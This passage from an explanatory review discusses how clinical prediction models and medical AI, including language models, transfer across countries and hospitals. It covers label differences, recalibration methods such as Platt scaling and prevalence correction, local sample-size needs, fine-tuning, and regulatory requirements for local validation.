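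Reti-CVD, a Korean system, estimates cardiovascular risk from retinal photographs. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* reports a test on about 48,000 people in UK Biobank, in which a higher score was associated with 1.41 times the hazard of cardiovascular disease after adjustment for QRISK3. The system's predecessor was developed using UK Biobank photographs, so the test may not have been fully independent. A hazard ratio also doesn't measure whether predicted risks match observed risks. *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification* describes a Dubai clinic that used Reti-CVD without recalibration, although nobody had validated it in the Middle East.

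### Changed meaning of the label

A label is the answer a model is trained to give, such as "this patient had a heart attack". Its meaning can change from place to place, as happened with risk scores when researchers counted angina in one cohort but not in another.

In the Korean data behind the heart-attack model, 95% of heart attacks were type 1, which usually starts with a clot in a coronary artery. The other 5% were type 2, in which the heart gets too little oxygen for another reason, such as a very fast heartbeat. In the European cohorts, about 20% were type 2. The model missed few heart attacks at its rule-out threshold, but more than half of the missed cases were type 2. When Champetier and colleagues removed type 2 cases at random to match the Korean proportion, the model missed fewer cases.

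They offer other explanations. Emergency physicians diagnosed the heart attacks in Korea and a central panel did so in Europe, so the physicians and the panel may have interpreted the same definition differently. The European patients also had more illnesses that can distort an ECG, and noise in the recordings may have differed.

The resulting miscalibration, with calibration slopes of 0.66 and 0.75, resembles that of the Pooled Cohort Equations in Kailuan. The model overestimated the probability of a heart attack for many patients it put above 20%. Among those it put below 2%, about 3.3% in one cohort and 2.4% in the other were having a heart attack.

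How well a model transfers also depends on what it predicts. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) describes models trained on Taiwanese health records and then adapted to American ones with a small number of local examples. Predictions of heart attack, pancreatic cancer and high blood pressure transferred well. Predictions of intensive care admission and readmission transferred less reliably, probably because these depend partly on how many beds a hospital has and whom it discharges early, whereas a heart attack is the same event in both countries.

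Disease labels taken from medical records can be unreliable even within one country. *CardioMeta* (2026) reports that a model trained on a US national health survey did much worse on hospital records. The hospital patients were sicker, and disease was also defined differently, because the survey used standard measurements and the hospital used what staff had recorded. In Otabor's Boston data, the field for grading a narrowed aortic valve was filled in for only 11.5% of scans. Treating every blank as a healthy valve would have missed 278 people with the condition, about an eighth of all cases, so the researchers used the measured blood flow and valve area instead.

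Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, made a sepsis model that has become the standard cautionary example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used the model to detect it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. One difference between the evaluations was that Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

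### Patterns peculiar to the source

Some AI models learn patterns that come from how an institution collects data, which has no close counterpart among risk scores. A Cox equation with seven factors can have the wrong weights, but it cannot detect which hospital department a record came from.

Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank data, is a well-documented example. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practitioners' records and participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every participant. Someone with no hospital records may have been healthy, or the records may be missing. Shmatko and colleagues found that these differences in record sources affected the model's predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times as high on average for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a blood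 infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high for these people.

Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker. The rest is an artefact, and it could distort predictions in Denmark, where the hospital register covers the whole population. An empty Danish record means the person has had no hospital diagnosis, whereas an empty British one may mean missing data. The British pattern would tend to make the model underestimate risk for Danes with empty records. This would hardly change the AUC, since those people do have a lower risk than the others. The close match between predicted and observed rates that Shmatko and colleagues describe is for British participants.

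The model also underestimates death rates at younger ages, because UK Biobank recruited people between 40 and 70 and so included nobody who had died before joining. A milder form of this selection bias made QRISK3 look inaccurate in UK Biobank, because the volunteers were unusually healthy. Unlike the bias in the model, that one affected the test of the score and not the score itself.

### Language models and the patient's country

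A language model that suggests diagnoses has no baseline survival that a researcher could look up and replace, but it still needs some assumption about how common each disease is. Suppose a patient's symptoms are five times as likely with malaria as without it. In a country where 1% of patients have malaria, a patient with these symptoms has about a 5% chance of having it. In a country where 30% do, the chance is 68%. A model that interprets the symptoms correctly but assumes the wrong country's frequency will be wrong by a factor of 14.

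*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined where such assumptions come from. It measured how strongly several language models linked diseases to demographic groups, and compared the results with actual American disease rates and with how often the diseases and groups were mentioned together in a large collection of training text. The models' assumptions differed substantially from the actual rates. Further training intended to improve the models' behaviour did little to remove inconsistencies between languages. The models were small by today's standards, and the study compared groups within the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about patients elsewhere.

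Telling a language model where the patient lives seems to help. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) at Google tested language models on more than 11,000 versions of questions about tropical and infectious diseases, and the answers improved when the question included details such as location and risk factors. Researchers do not always give the location. When Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with the language model Llama 3.1, they asked Llama to estimate a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, habits and past diagnoses. The published prompt does not mention a country, although the same profile implies very different risks in Japan and central Asia.

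Penda Health, a clinic chain in Nairobi, and OpenAI built local context into AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o, from the start. Its instructions included Kenyan guidelines, information about which diseases are common locally and Penda's own protocols. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied the assistant at 15 Penda clinics. It checked clinicians' notes during a visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician made the decision.

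The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had the assistant. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI staff were among the researchers.

The study compared clinicians who had the assistant with clinicians who had none, so it cannot show how much the Kenyan material contributed. A third group using the same model without local instructions would have measured that. The reviewers also counted poor history-taking and unsuitable prescriptions as errors, and these can occur even when a clinician knows how common each disease is.

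## How far does recalibration work for AI models?

Many AI models output a probability, such as a 50% chance that a patient is having a heart attack. Researchers can recalibrate these probabilities with the methods they use for risk scores, because those methods need only the original predictions and the local outcomes. The methods also have the same limits, which affect AI models more often.

### Platt scaling

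Machine-learning researchers usually call the correction Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it around 2000. He worked on support vector machines, which divide cases into two classes and output a margin (how far a case lies from the dividing line) instead of a probability. Platt fitted a logistic regression to turn margins into probabilities:

log odds = a + b × score

Platt scaling on a model's own log odds uses the same formula as refitting the intercept (a) and slope (b) of a risk score. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses "Platt scaling" and "logistic recalibration" as synonyms.

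*Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that researchers need to convert probabilities to log odds before applying Platt scaling. If they enter the probabilities directly, no choice of the parameters a and b will leave a perfectly calibrated model unchanged. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) explains why this mistake is easy to miss. Developers often discard many healthy cases from their training data, which makes the model's probabilities far too high, so even the wrong version of the method improves them. If the model is a logistic regression, changing its intercept corrects this inflation exactly.

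A common variant, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by one constant. This changes the spread of the predictions, but without an intercept it cannot correct for a disease being rarer in the new population.

### Correcting for disease frequency

Sometimes a hospital can correct the level without any patient outcomes of its own. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, built models that predict whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic. Their web application adjusts the predictions to a hospital's own resistance rate:

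local log odds = model's log odds − log odds of the training frequency + log odds of the local frequency

Suppose a model is trained on a group of patients, 10% of whom have a disease, and it gives someone a 50% probability of having it. That person's odds are 1 to 1, compared with 1 to 9 for the training group overall, so their results are nine times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. In a population where 2% have the disease, the overall odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%.

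The calculation is right only if the frequency of the disease is all that has changed. Sick people in the new place must resemble sick people in the old one, and the same must be true of well people. This fails if, for example, patients at the new hospital arrive later in their illness, when they are sicker.

If only the frequency of an event differs between two populations, a model's AUC and calibration slope stay the same. A researcher with some local outcomes can therefore check both to see whether anything else differs. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* reports a case where both changed. A regression model was moved from one American collection of intensive-care records, where 8.8% of patients had the event, to another, where 30% did. Its AUC fell from 0.708 to 0.598 and its calibration slope from 0.585 to 0.255,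 so more than the frequency had changed.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a way to check why new images differ from old ones when the new images have no diagnoses. Researchers adjust the mix of old images to match the disease frequency in the new ones, which they estimate from the model's output, and then compare the two sets. If the differences disappear, the change in disease frequency explains them; otherwise, the images themselves have changed, perhaps because of a different scanner.

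Simple arithmetic gives the estimate of frequency. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of well people, and in the new place it flags 13% of everyone. The frequency must then be (13 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or about 4.3%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that such methods have assumptions. If the model flagged only 8% of everyone, the formula would give a negative frequency, which would be a clear sign that it doesn't apply.

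Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested their correction by training on three American medical centres and predicting at a fourth, repeating this for each centre. The correction reduced the average calibration error in 15 of 20 comparisons, and from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points overall. Where local resistance differed from the training data by at least three points, it helped in four cases out of five, and the error fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the actual resistance rate of the test patients, which a hospital would have to estimate from earlier records. They also simulated a hospital with 40% resistance, where the error fell from 20 points to 6. But they changed only the frequency of resistance in that simulation, a condition that a real hospital might not meet.

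### How much local data?

A hospital that cannot rely on the condition has to collect outcomes and refit the intercept, the slope or both. A small sample can be misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

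*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* treats rules such as "at least 100 events" as a starting point, because the number needed depends on the model and the setting. One example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate, as about 43% do. Estimating this model's average error to within about 11% takes 423 patients, 182 of them with events. Estimating its calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949 patients, 408 of them with events. These figures are for testing a model, but a researcher also needs an estimate of the slope to correct it.

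Much smaller samples can remove most of a very large error. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, asked a language model to estimate the chance that hospital patients would die during their stay. It ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.926, but its average prediction was 31.2% and only 2.6% died. Framingham equations can overestimate risk in the same way, but by less. The formula that adjusts for disease frequency can't correct the language model, because nobody knows what death rate the model learned from its training text. Platt scaling on 50 patients with known outcomes cut the average error from 28.6 percentage points to about 3.

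An error of 3 points is still larger than the death rate. Fifty typical patients would include one death or none, too few to learn much about the level of risk, let alone the slope. According to the abstract, 50 to 200 patients brought the error down to 0.7 points, but the lowest error with 200 patients in the detailed results is 1.4 points, so reaching 0.7 probably took more than 200.

Any local threshold also needs its own data. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the model, recalibrating it and choosing a threshold on one group of local patients, then testing the result once on another group.

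### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it cannot repair a ranking that has become less accurate. In the intensive-care example above, the fitted correction turns a prediction of 10% into about 20% and one of 90% into about 43%. If the ranking were no better than chance, the slope would be zero and every patient would get the local average, which would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

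*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* gives an example with models that classify heart sound recordings. On one new collection, where 20.5% of recordings were abnormal, moving the decision threshold changed very little. The best model's precision (the share of flagged recordings that are truly abnormal), averaged over all thresholds, was 41%, compared with 20.5% for flagging at random.

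A model may also depend on the habits of local staff. Nurses and doctors measure patients more often when they are worried about them, so the pattern of measurements helps predict death, but only where staff have the same habits. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested this by deleting measurements from American intensive-care records. The advantage of models that used these patterns shrank as the records became sparser. Recalibration restored the advantage when half the measurements remained, and retraining on equally sparse records restored it even when only a quarter remained.

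A label can also mean different things in different places. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese radiologists to reread scans from a public collection that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The radiologists found a hernia worth reporting by local practice in only 33.9% of them. Lowering a model's intercept would correct the total number of hernias it predicts, but would not help it identify the ones Chinese radiologists report.

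### Recalibrate, fine-tune or start again?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data, which can change any of its weights. The GreenRFM study compared fine-tuning with lighter and heavier ways of adapting a model, trained on an American collection of abdominal scans, to a hospital in Anhui, China.

| Adaptation | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.705 |
| Rescale the network's internal signals to suit the local scans | 0.714 |
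| Retrain only the final layer | 0.768 |
| Both of these | 0.786 |
| Train a new model on local scans only | 0.804 |
| Fine-tune the whole model on local scans | 0.821 |

Recalibrating each finding's probability would have left the AUC at 0.705. The researchers attribute much of the gain from a new final layer to local disease frequencies, diagnostic thresholds and the meaning of labels. Disease frequency cannot explain any of the gain, because it does not affect the AUC for any single finding. The local labels came from the hospital's own radiology reports, so some of the improvement comes from learning how its radiologists write, which is useful if the model has to work with them.

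The MedJev study shows that the best choice depends on the outcome. No ordinary model trained on up to 1,000 local patients ranked patients by risk of death better than the language model. For predicting who would be admitted from the emergency department, 100 to 200 local patients were enough to match the language model, and with 1,000 the local model was clearly better (AUC 0.809 against 0.745 at triage). A general model has no information about a particular hospital's admission habits. The comparison probably overstates the language model's performance, because its developers adapted it using notes from the same hospital database they tested it on.

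Studies of models built from medical records disagree about how much local data is enough. *FoMoH* (2025) moved a model from Stanford to Columbia University's hospital in New York and trained a new final layer on Columbia's data. The transferred model consistently did worse than the same kind of model trained at Columbia. Records differed greatly between the two US hospitals, with an average of 118.4 recorded events per patient per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), by contrast, a model trained on other health systems' records needed only a handful of local examples to beat one trained on the test hospital's own data. Its developers had first aligned the medical codes, more than 20% of which did not match. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*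 (2026) found that fine-tuning on all of a new hospital's data brought performance close to that of a local model.

Fine-tuning on too little data can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports that this happened to a model for measuring the heads of unborn babies when researchers fine-tuned it on very few images from a cheap handheld scanner. Even with more images, neither fine-tuning nor adding a constant to the model's measurements brought them closer to the clinical record. Part of the remaining gap came from the record, so no change to the model can reduce that part.

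Other corrections have had mixed results. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tested several on microscope slides from an outside hospital. Only one, rescaling the image features using the hospital's own unlabelled slides, met its target for all four models. The model that gained most from it lost sensitivity, so it missed more disease.

### When the output is advice

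All these methods need a predicted probability and an outcome to compare it with. A chatbot that advises someone how to care for an ageing parent gives no probability, and no later event shows whether the advice was right. Developers therefore use other references, such as local guidelines and expert judgement. The Kenyan clinics gave their assistant national treatment rules. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, OpenAI had 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries write the criteria for good answers.

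For moral and political questions, researchers mostly use surveys. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and morals. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 translations. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that no other kind of data covers so many countries in a comparable form.

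The best-known comparison is by Tao and colleagues, who gave survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues reported that naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to local opinion in 71% to 81% of countries, so the 2026 paper goes too far in saying that the pattern held whatever country the prompt named. Durmus and colleagues had also found in 2023 that naming a country shifted a model's answers, but that the new answers could reflect stereotypes.

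These results look like a Framingham baseline, a default that comes from one part of the world. If the resemblance were close, a developer could measure a model's lean in each language and subtract it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested for such a lean on 14 political topics. The position that a model treats as neutral shifted with the language of the prompt, but the gap between two languages varied by topic and sometimes reversed, so subtracting one constant for each language would not correct the lean.

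People in different countries can also share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which compares newer models with survey answers, has separate English-language groups for Britain, Kenya and the United States.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that a survey shows what people believe, but the developer still has to decide what a chatbot should do with that information. If 10 of 100 similar patients have a heart attack, 10% is the right prediction for each of them. If 70% of a country's people hold some view, a chatbot that gives that view to 70% of users matches the survey, but the answer each person gets is a matter of chance. If it gives everyone the majority view, it ignores the other 30%. If it describes both views, it matches neither figure but may be the most useful.

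### What laws and reporting standards ask

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making local validity a legal duty. Article 10 requires that the data used to train and test a high-risk system reflect the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if its developers trained and tested it on data from that setting.

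These rules do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls this the most consequential change in the package. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the category in which the original Act placed most medical devices. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements, the one on quality management.

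Article 10 is about data, so complying with it does not guarantee that a system's probabilities are right. Developers could train a model on local records and still inflate its probabilities by discarding healthy patients from the data. A model trained abroad that a hospital has recalibrated on enough of its own patients might be more accurate than that local model.

Checklists for studies of prediction models cover calibration, but they can't oblige a hospital to test a model locally. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, lists 27 items for researchers to report, including where their data came from, how they measured calibration and whether they updated the model for particular groups or settings. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, a 2025 revision of the PROBAST checklist, to judge a study's risk of bias and whether its participants, inputs and outcomes suit the intended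 use.

American guidance is mostly advisory. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers test AI devices on data that represent the intended patients and plan how to monitor performance after sale. Its guidance on planned changes lets manufacturers get advance approval for later modifications, including ones for a single hospital. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to check AI tools locally and keep monitoring them.

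The World Health Organization's 2023 advice to regulators recommends testing AI models on independent data that represent the population and setting where they will be used, and monitoring high-risk systems more closely after launch. Its 2024 guidance on large language and image models calls for independent audits after release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age and race.

Monitoring requires outcomes, which can be scarce or slow to arrive. A hospital must confirm whether each of about 1,750 patients has a disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its prevalence from 2% to 3%. For a ten-year risk score, it would also have to wait ten years for the outcomes.

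### Can poor health systems afford local testing?

A common objection to local validation is that the places that most need it can't do it. Even in the United States, small hospitals may be unable to. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They applied published sample-size rules to a large urban hospital in Tennessee and two small, mainly rural ones in the same network. The large hospital needed about 14,200 records and had 42,300. The small ones needed about 16,500 and 15,300 but had 3,187 and 905. The smallest recorded about 1,600 predictions in 2024. At that rate it would take almost ten years to collect enough, and the score would be out of date by then.

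The numbers are so large partly because the score ranks patients poorly (its C-index was 0.56 at the smallest hospital), so most predictions are close together and the slope is hard to estimate. A hospital that refits only the intercept needs fewer records.

Pooling the three hospitals' data did not solve the problem. The large hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the records, so the correction mostly suited its patients. Brown and colleagues also tried copying records to enlarge the small samples. This seemed to help at one hospital, but probably by chance, because copies contain no new information. In their second experiment, on intensive-care records from across the country, copying made almost no difference.

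That experiment does suggest when a small sample is worth using. The table shows how far the intercept and slope were from their ideal values after each correction, so lower numbers are better. All four groups of hospitals had fewer records than the rules require.

| Hospitals | Correction from the main hospital | Pooled correction | Local records only | Best synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
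| North-east, group 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| North-east, group 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| North-east, group 3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| South, smallest hospitals | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The borrowed correction was far off in the north-east, where even an undersized local sample did much better. It was already close in the south, where the local sample made it worse. Synthetic records, which a neural network generates to resemble real ones, never performed best in this table. Brown and colleagues still consider them promising, and found that mixing them with copied records worked best for the third north-eastern group.

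When a hospital cannot collect even a small sample, its laboratory may already publish how often each infection resists each drug, which is all the frequency correction needs. Researchers can similarly use death rates instead of a cohort to recalibrate a risk score. *Bridging Data Gaps in Healthcare* reviews transfer learning, which uses limited local data to adapt a model from a richer setting. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, transfer learning worked better than the alternatives, and British models did worst when Vietnamese hospitals used them unchanged. The adapted models still had AUCs of only 0.663 to 0.727.

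Hospitals can also share the work of testing a model. The Kenyan study of an ECG model, for example, found about 200 patients with a weak ventricle across its eight facilities, roughly the number needed for a calibration curve. One such study could serve many clinics with similar patients and equipment, although each clinic would still need to check that its patients are similar to those in the study.
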